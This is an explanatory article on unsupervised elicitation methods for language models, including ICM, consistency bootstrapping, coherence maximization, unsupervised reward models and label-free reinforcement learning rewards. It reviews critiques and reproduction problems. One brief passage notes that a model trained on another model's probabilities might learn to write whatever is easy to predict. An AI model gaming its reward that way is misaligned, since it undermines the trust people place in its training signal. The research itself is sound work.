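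These checks make an ordinary programming mistake unlikely, but Shrivastava and colleagues found another way the answers to TruthfulQA could leak. In their announcement, Wen and colleagues say the consistency rule for that dataset is that two different answers to a question can't both be correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule Wen and colleagues actually used depends on the golden labels. It requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they don't.

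One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule requires all four to get the same label. A model that knows London is a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about it. If a question has six answers, there are normally 64 ways to label them, but this rule leaves two, so it supplies five of the six bits needed. Deleting the label column from the file wouldn't remove this information if the file still showed which answers belonged together.

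The leak affects the labels that ICM produced for training, since Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test examples. It can't explain the whole result, because accuracy fell only moderately when they removed the consistency rule from TruthfulQA, and zero-shot accuracy had been around 60%. But ICM was only 1.1 points behind the golden labels, so even a moderate drop matters for the claim that it matched them. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't use golden labels, so the GSM8K result is cleaner than the TruthfulQA result.

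Llama might also have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. Wen and colleagues can't check this directly, because Meta hasn't released the training text. They point out that zero-shot accuracy was close to chance (48% on GSM8K and 50% on Alpaca) and that they had turned the original questions into true-or-false judgements. Low zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence against memorization, though, because a model that had memorized GSM8K might still fail a zero-shot test, much as the small logic model did. Stronger evidence is that ICM also worked when Wen and colleagues built reward models from private data for training chat assistants, which wasn't in the pretraining text of the base model they used there.

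### Bad starting labels and missing rules

The search starts from eight random labels, so an unlucky draw could lead it to the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, comparing random starting labels with eight golden ones and with eight wrong ones. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

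This is evidence that the meaning of "true" has some influence on the search. Eight wrong labels are consistent with the inverted concept, but the search mostly recovered from starting with them. It can recover because it revisits old labels and because each new label depends on the model's own sense of the question as well as on the examples in the prompt. The rule based on golden labels may also have helped, since correcting one answer to a question also corrects the others.

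The consistency rule mattered far more for some tasks than for others. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. Alpaca's comparisons may give the model less information for choosing a label, so that repeating the last one is the easiest pattern to continue. Wen and colleagues conclude that dropping the rule often leaves the best runs as good as before but makes this collapse into a single label more likely. They therefore regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. However, a commenter on the forum version of their announcement, who had mentored follow-up experiments, wrote that those experiments had made him more sceptical of this explanation.

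### Why ICM beats CCS

CCS scored 10 points lower than ICM on GSM8K, 28 lower on TruthfulQA and 15 lower on Alpaca. It trailed even though Wen and colleagues gave it one advantage by reporting its best layer and the better of its two possible signs for each dataset, choices that require golden labels.

They attribute the difference to the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues identified, which is that many features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss. Mutual predictability excludes nearly all arbitrary labellings, because a model can't predict a label from the others if the labels have no pattern. The remaining labellings follow patterns that the model can recognise and continue. There are far fewer of these, but they needn't include the intended concept (ICM failed when the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun), and they may include several others.

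The two methods also use the labels differently. With CCS, the model reads one question at a time, while ICM shows it many labeled examples at once or fine-tunes it on them. Showing examples or fine-tuning could improve accuracy regardless of how the search chose the labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe on the ICM principle to compare the objectives more directly. It searches for labels that can be predicted by a probe fitted to the other labels. On a few standard datasets, it did about as well as CCS, and both were often close to a probe trained with golden labels. They find this unsurprising in hindsight, because both methods favour directions that separate the examples into two groups with a wide gap between them. The similar results suggest that much of ICM's lead comes from using the language model itself as the classifier, rather than from a better objective. On TruthfulQA,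 the leaked answers probably also contributed.

### Coherent labels that are wrong

One reason to expect labels that predict one another to be accurate is that correct answers have a common source. Two correct solutions to related problems use the same mathematics, whereas there are many ways to make a mistake.

Qiu and colleagues found some evidence for this with deliberately deceptive answers. They had GPT-5 write solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, either honestly or with instructions to be "incorrect but convincing". They then scored the solutions with a model that has only 0.6 billion parameters. This model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored each solution separately. But the honest solutions in a group made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did. Qiu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

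Their theory concerns a slightly different quantity from the one ICM maximizes. They define coherence as the joint probability of a whole set of answers, which is the product of each answer's probability given the answers before it. Mutual predictability instead conditions each answer on all the others, so the answers can support one another circularly.

A variant of their example about sauces shows the difference. Suppose that 1% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and that nobody else uses it for either. Everyone else chooses between mustard and something else for burgers and, independently, between ketchup and something else for chips, with equal probability. Then:

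| Answers | Probability of each answer given the other | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| mayonnaise, mayonnaise | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| mustard, ketchup | 0.50 | 0.2475 |

Mutual predictability favours mayonnaise, although only one person in a hundred would give those answers. Joint probability favours mustard and ketchup.

Joint probability gives little protection either when there are many labels. Suppose a model assigns some unusual worldview a probability a million times lower than the truth as an explanation of the labels, a penalty of about 20 bits. If the model can predict each of the worldview's 1,000 labels with a probability of 0.99, but each true label with a probability of only 0.9, the worldview gains about 138 bits and scores higher overall. A simple dogma could be more predictable than the truth in this way, because the truth includes exceptions and facts that the model has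 only partly learned.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Their theory avoids this only if the true answers are more coherent, by the model's own estimate, than a typical set of answers drawn from the model. In one experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, they repeatedly resampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time showing the model its other answers. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, so the answers became more alike in a way unrelated to their accuracy. After 2,048 rounds, the model described photosynthesis as an invitation to explore "biochemical becoming".

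ICM can also produce different sets of labels for the same questions, depending on what the prompt asks for. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used it to infer the opinions of particular groups, such as Republicans or people in Jordan. They kept α at 50 and the same temperature limits. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B inferred the labels, and the chat version then received them as worked examples and answered new questions on the group's behalf. On international survey questions, the chat version's accuracy was 71.7% with the inferred labels and 71.2% with golden labels (the group's most common answers). On questions about American politics, it was 81.9% with the inferred labels and 81.0% with golden labels.

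These results are encouraging for representing the views of different groups. They also show a risk in using ICM to elicit truth, since labels describing what some group believes can be coherent enough for it to find. With TruthfulQA, only the wording of the prompt and the model's associations with the word "true" direct the search towards facts instead of common opinion.

The method depends on what the model has read. With OLMo 3 7B, a smaller base model, prompting with ICM's examples gave worse answers than zero-shot prompting on three of four datasets. Accuracy was lowest for Nigeria among the countries in the survey. Mahbub and colleagues then supplied one real survey answer in each of four splits of the data, choosing the questions whose inferred labels were least predictable from the others. When they reran the search with those answers fixed, accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than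 30 points to 70%. It reached only 42% when they supplied answers to four randomly chosen questions instead.

The coherence score fell when they added the real answers, while accuracy rose. A lower score is expected, because fixing some labels in advance leaves the search fewer options. But the labels with the higher score were less accurate, and without the survey nobody could have known that from the score.

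## Simpler methods and why they work

ICM gives the model labelled examples to read, bases each new label on earlier ones, repairs contradictions, and maximizes a score for mutual predictability. Any of these could account for its accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues tested them separately, using methods that need less compute and leave out the score. They used the same four datasets and Llama base models as Wen and colleagues.

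### The cheap procedures

The simplest method puts a few training examples in the prompt, randomly labels half of them "true" and half "false", and then asks about a new example. The labels carry no information about which solutions are correct, but the examples still show the model what kind of text to expect, that the answer is one of two words, and that each word is about equally common. That may be enough for the model to answer well. In the small logic model, for instance, worked examples helped mostly by moving the threshold between YES and NO.

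Shrivastava and colleagues enforced consistency without any search. For each GSM8K question, they found the solution with the highest score for "true". If that score was above zero, they labelled this solution true, along with every other solution that gave the same number, and labelled the rest false. In the earlier version of the pencil problem, two correct solutions had margins of 5.1 and 4.6, two incorrect ones had 3.8 and 3.1, and the model labelled all four true. This method labels the solution with the 5.1 margin true, along with the other solution whose answer is 5, and labels the remaining two false. All four labels are now correct, although the model's threshold is unchanged. On Alpaca, the method compares the scores for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" and labels the higher one true, so a general tendency to say "true" cancels out.

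Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions as worked examples for its next predictions:

1. Get zero-shot labels for a random subset of the training examples.
2. Use eight of these, four labelled true and four labelled false, as worked examples in a prompt for labelling another subset.
3. Use 128 of the new labels, again half true and half false, as worked examples for the test questions.

A variant keeps only the 64 most confident "true" predictions and the 64 most confident "false" predictions out of every 512.

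Shrivastava and colleagues also used each method for fine-tuning. They labelled 512 training examples, trained the model on them, had the updated model label the next 512, and repeated this until they had gone through the training set three times. They then tested the model with no examples in the prompt.

### Results by dataset

| | Random labels in the prompt | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | a single example comes within a point of golden examples | little left to gain |
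| GSM8K | stops at about 61%, compared with 68% for golden examples | needs two rounds to help much |
| TruthfulQA | four examples add about 13 points to zero-shot accuracy | gets closer to golden examples with each round |
| Author gender | worse than zero-shot | matches golden examples after one round |

To compare the datasets, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

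share recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (golden − zero-shot)

On GSM8K, four random examples added about 10 points, so zero-shot accuracy was about 51%. Golden examples reached 68%, a gain of 17 points, and random labels therefore recovered 10/17 of the gap, or 59%. The ranges across GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA were:

| Share of the gap recovered | In the prompt | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
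| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The author-gender task doesn't fit this pattern. Zero-shot accuracy was already about 75%, and golden examples only raised it to about 78%. Perhaps random labels help when the model hasn't identified the task from the prompt alone, and otherwise lower accuracy.

The 51% may also explain why GSM8K needs two rounds of bootstrapping. Labels that are right 51% of the time are almost random, so the first round can't do much more than it would with random labels, but it can still produce labels that are right about 61% of the time. Suppose an ideal reader has to decide whether the labels in a prompt track correctness with 39% random errors or are simply random. The odds in favour of correctness are only 1.3 to 1 if five of eight labels are right, but about 54 to 1 if 80 of 128 are right, even though the accuracy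 is the same. A long prompt of mediocre labels can therefore identify a concept that a short one can't. This only works if the errors have no pattern. If the model wrongly approves every long solution, the next prompt will also contain evidence for the rule that long solutions are correct.

Selecting the most confident predictions gave little lasting benefit. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter of the zero-shot labels were much more accurate than average, and selecting confident labels improved the first-round results, but most of this advantage was gone after two rounds. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the most confident quarter were only slightly more accurate than average, and selecting confident labels made little difference. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most a point or two on any dataset.

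Fine-tuning on zero-shot labels, with contradictions resolved as in the pencil example, performed almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. The consistency rule requires several candidate answers to each question, so someone with a single answer to check couldn't use it. For this reason, Shrivastava and colleagues applied it only to the training labels in their main comparison.

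### Trouble with the original search

Shrivastava and colleagues took the accuracy figures for ICM from the original paper because they couldn't reproduce them. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the author-gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and then gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires golden labels. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

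The failed attempts don't show that the published results were wrong, since they cover two of the four tasks, and one member of the original team had reproduced the results with separate code and another base model. But an unsupervised method is hard to rely on if its accuracy can collapse partway through and nothing in the method reveals the collapse.

The search is also expensive, because rescoring the existing labels for every new one takes one pass through the model per label. Over a whole run of *n* examples, this adds up to at least about *n*²/2 passes:

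- 256 examples take about 33,000 passes.
- 2,560 examples take about 3.3 million.

Working in batches keeps the number down, but the method then has to find the concept separately in each one. Labelling 256 examples took hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four H200s, which are high-end AI chips. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with 128-example prompts and in a few minutes with prompts of up to 32, because the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of examples.

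The original prompts ended with a stray space, which made the simpler methods look weaker in the original experiments than they are. But the published ICM figures also come from prompts with the space, while Shrivastava and colleagues removed it from theirs, so the new comparison may be unfair to ICM.

Shrivastava and colleagues kept the consistency rule for comparison, so both sides benefit from its leak on TruthfulQA. They also noticed another way the rule can leak answers. In the question about Europe's biggest non-capital city, it makes the four wrong answers either all true or all false. The all-true labelling contradicts itself, so its labels may be hard for a model to predict from one another. The search can then reject all four cities without using any knowledge of capitals. The gains from bootstrapping alone are better evidence on TruthfulQA, because that method doesn't use the rule.

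### What remains of the claim

The central observation still holds that, on these datasets, a base model given no golden labels can get close to the accuracy that a few thousand of them would give it. The evidence for this is now better, because methods that take little compute and that other people can run also get close to that accuracy.

Wen and colleagues credited their method's success to mutual predictability, but methods that never compute it recover most or all of the gap. Mutual predictability may still contribute indirectly, because bootstrapping chooses each label in light of other labels, which tends to make the labels predict one another. But the experiments do show that the elaborate search for a high score isn't needed here. Wen and colleagues had themselves abandoned this search for texts too long to fit in one prompt. Their scalable version is much closer to consistent bootstrapping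 than to simulated annealing. It labels everything zero-shot, settles contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction, and then repeatedly trains on part of the data and relabels the rest.

Matching golden labels also looks less impressive than it did. If a single randomly labelled example nearly matches them on Alpaca, the benchmark was mostly measuring whether the model understood the format. The datasets were also favourable because true and false were about equally common, every example had a definite answer, and no other feature was more salient than the intended one. Canavan and colleagues argue that such datasets give overoptimistic results. Even on these datasets, golden labels performed better when the training sets were more than ten times larger.

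### Coherence as a short description

It's still odd that a model can improve by reading its own guesses. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that self-improvement can't create information the model doesn't already have. Any gain has to come from making better use of the information it has. Qiu and colleagues propose a theory of how that happens.

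Their central quantity is the coherence of a set of answers, the logarithm of its joint probability:

C = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

where y₁ is the answer to the first question, y₂ the answer to the second, and so on. With a perfectly consistent set of probabilities, the order of the questions makes no difference. For a real language model this is only approximately true.

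The number −C is also the length of a description of the answers. A good code gives short descriptions to likely messages and long ones to unlikely messages. A message with probability 1/8, for example, takes three bits. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one that takes the fewest bits to write down for someone who already has the pretrained model. Answers that follow from a few common principles take few bits to describe because the early ones make the later ones predictable.

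In the original version of the sauce example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. For each food, the others choose independently and with equal probability between two options other than mayonnaise. Mustard is then more popular on burgers than mayonnaise, at 35% compared with 30%, and ketchup is more popular on chips by the same margin. A model that answers each question separately would output mustard and ketchup. But only 17.5% of people choose that pair, which takes 2.5 bits to describe, while mayonnaise on both takes 1.7 bits. Maximizing coherence therefore selects mayonnaise on both, which are the answers of a single consistent person, over the most popular answer to each question.

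Statistical learning theory gives a reason to think that short descriptions generalize. There are few short descriptions, so it would be a coincidence if one of them fitted many checked answers and was wrong about the rest. Suppose that N randomly chosen answers have been checked against the truth. Qiu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of every answer set on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the checked ones by at most

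√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where L is the length of the answer set's description in bits. With 10,000 checked answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 10 percentage points for a description of 100 bits and 32 points for one of 1,000 bits.

### The theorem and the conjecture

The same answers can have different description lengths under different models. Theorem 5.5 applies to methods that seek high accuracy on labelled examples minus a penalty for description length. Among these methods, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from measuring length with the available model that is closest to the process generating the right answers. The closest model is the one for which encoding the right answers wastes the fewest bits on average. Qiu and colleagues take the pretrained model to be the best candidate.

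The theorem assumes that the labelled examples are a fair sample of the questions that matter, and it is an asymptotic result about the worst case. It compares only guarantees, so a method with a weaker guarantee might still be more accurate in practice. Qiu and colleagues say they haven't compared their penalty with other kinds in an experiment.

More importantly for unsupervised elicitation, the theorem is about a method that has labels. Conjecture 5.9 is meant to cover the case without them, and it builds on an identity. Let A be the answers to the new questions and B the text that the model was trained on. Then

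log P(A | B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A) − log P(B)

The training text is fixed, so the last term doesn't depend on the answers. Choosing the most probable answers given the text therefore means choosing answers that are simple in themselves and make the text easy to predict, so the text is used in place of the missing labels.

Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with the right number of unlabelled questions, maximizing coherence on those questions becomes equivalent, in the limit, to the penalized search with labels. That number grows with the amount of independent training data of the same kind as the new questions, and with the accuracy of the pretrained model. Other things being equal, halving the model's error rate quadruples the number. Their supporting argument is heuristic and assumes that log-probability rises roughly in proportion to accuracy and that the averages per question stabilize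 as the number of questions grows. They haven't proved the conjecture, and use it only for intuition and as a rough guide to how many unlabelled questions to include.

If this explanation is right, accuracy could suffer on topics that people have written little about. A large batch of new questions on such a topic can easily outnumber the relevant training data, and the answers may then be chosen mostly for how well they fit one another. Qiu and colleagues expect that the loss could be arbitrarily large. Questions that no human can answer are likely to be on such topics.

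### Resampling the answers

Nobody can compute the coherence of every possible set of answers, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique from statistics:

1. Start with some answer to every question.
2. Pick a question at random and delete its answer.
3. Have the model answer it again, with all the other questions and answers in the prompt.
4. Repeat.

This method also works for free-form text, because the model writes a new answer instead of comparing all the possible labels. A setting called β controls how strongly the sampling favours likely answers. After enough steps, the procedure visits each set of answers in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power β. It would visit the mayonnaise pair 1.7 times as often as mustard and ketchup at β = 1, and 2.9 times as often at β = 2.

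The guarantee may hold only after a very large number of steps. In the sauce example, nobody combines ketchup with mayonnaise. If the procedure starts with mustard and ketchup, it can never change one answer to mayonnaise while the other stays in the prompt, so it never reaches the more coherent pair. The guarantee excludes such cases by requiring that a series of single changes, each with nonzero probability, can lead from any set of answers to any other. If those probabilities are tiny, the procedure can still be stuck for a long time.

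Qiu and colleagues relate the earlier methods to this one. Debate, in which two copies of a model answer each other's arguments, is the special case with only two questions. ICM maximizes a quantity closely related to coherence. A simple form of bootstrapping, where every new answer stays in the prompt for the next question, approximates the same distribution when β is close to 1. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a version that always takes the more probable label, which corresponds to a very high β, and there the approximation gives no useful guarantee. The theory therefore suggests why their method works but doesn't strictly cover it.

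In the main experiment, the model solved GSM8K problems instead of judging solutions. It was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions, so the experiment didn't test a base model. In each of 100 runs, the model answered 100 questions and then revised its answers over 40 rounds. To save time, each round kept a random portion of the answers in the prompt and resampled the rest together. When each round kept a quarter of the answers, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In a later set of runs, Qiu and colleagues also used the final answers as worked examples for 200 new questions. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38 and 40%, regardless of the portion kept.

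The improvement is real, but Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under its own testing conditions. Resampling may therefore have recovered an ability that a better prompt would also have brought out, as one would expect if the model received no new information.

In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, which Qiu and colleagues suspect was highly coherent but inaccurate. They prevented most of these collapses by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt, without the model's revised answers in it. After many rounds, the text also sometimes became unnatural.

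In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested which kind of model is best for measuring coherence. They took eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions and compared the answers' coherence with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. As the measuring model grew larger, the trend was most favourable for base models and least favourable for chat models, with models trained to reason in between. They conclude that training on human preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy. That would support using base models for elicitation, but eight chatbots is a very small sample, and the ratings measure whether people like the answers rather than whether they are true.

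### When the prior favours a falsehood

A conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues argue that the search favors theories that fit what the model has already read, because a theory that contradicts most of it takes many bits to describe. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right answers.

Their reply is convincing for falsehoods that the training text contradicts, but much less so for falsehoods it repeats. The theory defines accuracy as agreement with the process that produced the labelled examples. If those examples are correct answers, accuracy has its usual meaning. But a base model's examples are whatever people wrote, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat mistakes as often as people write them.

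Suppose a base model has to answer three questions about common myths. It puts a 40% chance on the answers coming from a careful writer, who is right about each myth 90% of the time, and a 60% chance on them coming from an ordinary writer, who repeats each myth 90% of the time.

| Answers | Joint probability | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 0.29 | 1.8 bits |
| A particular mixture of true answers and myths | 0.04–0.05 | 4.3–4.7 bits |
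| All three myths | 0.44 | 1.2 bits |

The true answers meet Qiu and colleagues' condition, since they take 1.8 bits compared with an average of 2.2 for sets drawn from the model. But the three myths take even fewer bits, so maximizing coherence selects them. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't guarantee that maximizing coherence will select the true answers when there are no labels.

A single label changes the outcome. If someone checks one of the myths and keeps the true answer fixed in the prompt, the probability that the writer is careful rises from 40% to 86%. The other two answers then have a 70% chance of both being true and a 12% chance of both being myths. A label on a question that both writers answer the same way would not have changed these probabilities.

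## Training on the model's own judgments

An assistant has to write answers as well as judge them, so labels are only a first step towards building one. Wen and colleagues used their model's labels in place of the human ratings in RLHF, training first a reward model and then an assistant. They wanted to elicit the concept of preference.

### From answer pairs to an assistant

They started with 5,000 pairs of answers to users' requests. For each pair, the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Examples of this kind can run to thousands of tokens, which is too long for the usual ICM search, so they used the scalable version, which replaces worked examples in a prompt with fine-tuning:

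1. Have the base model label every statement.
2. Resolve contradictions between a comparison and its reverse in favour of the more confident verdict.
3. Divide the data at random into several parts, called folds, with both versions of a comparison in the same fold.
4. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on all the other folds and have it relabel the fold it hasn't seen.
5. Resolve contradictions again, merge the folds, train the model on the new labels, and repeat from step 3.

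Predicting each label from all the others would take a separate fine-tuned model for every label. Splitting the labels into ten folds reduces this to ten models per round. The model that relabels a fold must not have trained on it, because it could then repeat the old labels from memory. Both versions of a comparison go in the same fold, because a model that had learned "A is better than B" could reject the reverse without judging the answers.

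A reward model turns such comparisons into a score *r* for each answer. In the usual method, the predicted probability that A is better is

P(A better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the model predicts a 73% chance that A is better. Reinforcement learning then ran for 250,000 episodes, again starting from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. In each episode the assistant wrote an answer, and the reward model's score determined whether such answers became more or less likely. A second assistant, for comparison, learned from a reward model trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production.

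On average, the two assistants did equally well. The one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

This result is more modest than the one in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, the unsupervised assistant beat the human-supervised one in 60% of direct comparisons after 20,000 episodes. The labels and the reward model came from an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and Wen and colleagues call this choice an oversight. Both assistants were also much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one.

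### When human labels win

Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The unsupervised ones had these average accuracies:

| Base model | 512 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Reward models trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat those trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. The comparison is reasonable if labels are expensive and requests are cheap. When both had 5,000 pairs, the unsupervised reward model was slightly ahead of the human-supervised one with Haiku but behind it with Sonnet.

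Much of the difference came from two hard parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on maths. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Using a stronger model improved the unsupervised method, as Wen and colleagues had hoped, but the stronger model also made better use of good human labels. They still expect unsupervised training to outperform training on human labels once models are far better than people at the task.

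The more accurate reward model didn't produce a better assistant overall, and other research suggests this isn't unusual. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that score each step of a solution without needing labelled steps or correct final answers. They were competitive with supervised ones even though they didn't locate every error, and the paper concludes that accuracy is an incomplete guide to a reward model's usefulness. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that, for captions and images, a reward model's benchmark rank didn't predict how well it picked the best of several candidates.

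### A reward model as the judge

Another reward model, which Anthropic used in production, graded the two assistants. In the June 2025 version, this was the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A production reward model is presumably trained at least partly on human ratings, so the comparison measures how well each assistant scores on a learned approximation of human preferences.

This probably gave the human-supervised assistant an advantage, because its reward model was trained on similar ratings. That makes the unsupervised assistant's results on chat and safety more impressive. However, the judge and the unsupervised reward model may come from similar base models and share unintended preferences, such as for confident or neatly organised prose. The weaker results on maths and code are harder to attribute to such preferences, since answers there are mostly right or wrong.

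The judge is least useful when human raters are wrong, which is the situation that motivates this research. If an assistant gave a correct answer that human raters tend to reject, a judge trained on their ratings could mark it down. So the experiment can't show that a model's own labels lead to better judgement than people have, though it does show that they can replace ordinary human labels for much of an assistant's training.

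### Whose preference?

A base model is trained on many reviews, complaints and thank-you notes, so it has probably learned what people usually call helpful. A particular developer may want something different.

The poem test that ICM failed is an extreme case of this difference. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that poem counted as the better one. Llama 3.1 70B had to pick the better poem in each pair, and its labels were no more accurate than guessing, because the word "better" doesn't suggest a poem that mentions the sun.

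Developers' wishes are less arbitrary than this, but some of them are still decisions rather than common knowledge. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. One answer lists the combinations so that the user can avoid them, and the other declines to say. The first is more helpful, but some people would call the second more harmless. The statement that the model judges doesn't specify which quality should take priority. A search for predictable labels will tend to resolve all such conflicts by the same rule, which may not be the developer's. A reader who tried ICM on moral dilemmas made a similar point in a comment on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, comparing ICM to a method that finds whatever explains most of the variation in the data.

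*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four base models. On everyday cases, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, ICM raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, where the model picks the more pleasant of two outcomes, accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%. The benchmark uses judgements from English speakers in the US, Canada and the UK, and excludes cases on which they disagreed. High accuracy therefore means that the model can predict the judgements of a fairly narrow group when its members agree.

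Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model on about 199,000 examples. ICM labelled 4,000 of them, and an initial reward model labelled the rest. The final reward model was right 71 to 75% of the time, close to its human-supervised counterpart. Yet the assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels. A reward model that was no more accurate seems unlikely to produce such a large advantage, so the comparison may have measured something other than moral judgement.

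Small changes of wording can also change which concept a model applies. In a test for social bias, Alizadeh and colleagues had models judge statements about human rights for 213 groups of people, and counted a denial of a right as an error. Base models erred on 12.0% of statements, chat models on 9.9%, and ICM on 4.1%. All of them did much better when the statements said that people "should have" a right rather than "have" it. A model that answers "false" to the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country, for example, may be describing the world rather than expressing a bias.

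### Adding a constitution and human checks

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, ICM, gives limited control over how the finished model behaves. They suggest, but haven't tested, combining it with constitutional AI, which trains an assistant to follow a written constitution. ICM would label which of two answers follows the constitution more closely, and the rest of the training would stay the same. People would then check whether the model had understood the principles as intended.

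A constitution could settle the conflict over cleaning products with one sentence, for example that the assistant should explain common household dangers. A base model can't supply this kind of information itself. But people can read a written principle in more than one way, and a search for coherent labels may select a reading that nobody intended. The human checks are meant to catch this, and they work when a person can tell from the answers that the model has misread a principle. On tasks that people can't evaluate, the checkers would need help. Wen and colleagues mention scalable oversight, a group of techniques for using AI to help people supervise AI.

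### Rewarding votes and confidence

Some methods skip the reward model and compute a reward during training from the language model's own behaviour. Most of this research uses maths problems, so the concept being elicited is again correctness rather than preference.

*Co-RL* (2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which the model solves each problem several times and the solutions that reach the most common answer are rewarded. If five of eight attempts at the pencil problem give 5, two give 4 and one gives 8, the five attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, but each attempt must end in an answer that a program can compare with the others.

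Another method, Intuitor, rewards confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give its reward for a solution *y* to a problem *x* as

r(x, y) = average over all tokens of D(U ‖ π)

where π is the model's probability distribution for the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With only two possible tokens, the reward would be 0 if the model gave each a probability of 50%, about 0.51 at 90% to 10%, and about 1.61 at 99% to 1%. It doesn't depend on which token is right.

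In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) say that neither reward suits open-ended requests well. They instead reward answers to which a separate model assigns high probability. The model being trained can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, but it might still learn to write whatever the other model can easily predict.

### Why the favourite answer wins

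He and colleagues show mathematically that these rewards sharpen what a model already favours. Let *p* be the probability that the model reaches its most common answer. With majority voting, if the reward stayed fixed and training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Each such update multiplies the odds of the favourite answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. If the most common answer never changes and each step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1.

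The calculation is the same whether the model's favourite answer to the pencil problem is 5 or 4. Training on one problem therefore turns a weak preference into a strong one without adding information about which answer is right. He and colleagues trained a base model with 1.7 billion parameters separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding it for low uncertainty. The training changed whether the model's top answer was correct on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became surer of its original answer, right or wrong.

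However, training on one problem can help with another. He et al. also trained the model on six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. Each time, the model began to correctly answer two other problems it had been getting wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on a wrong majority answer does little harm unless the errors on many problems push the model in the same direction. Each update adds together the changes from a whole batch of problems, often hundreds. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

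To test this, they compared the update from each reward with the update from the correct answers. In the table, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction on average, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they point in opposing directions. Estimates can be slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Agreement with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
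| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
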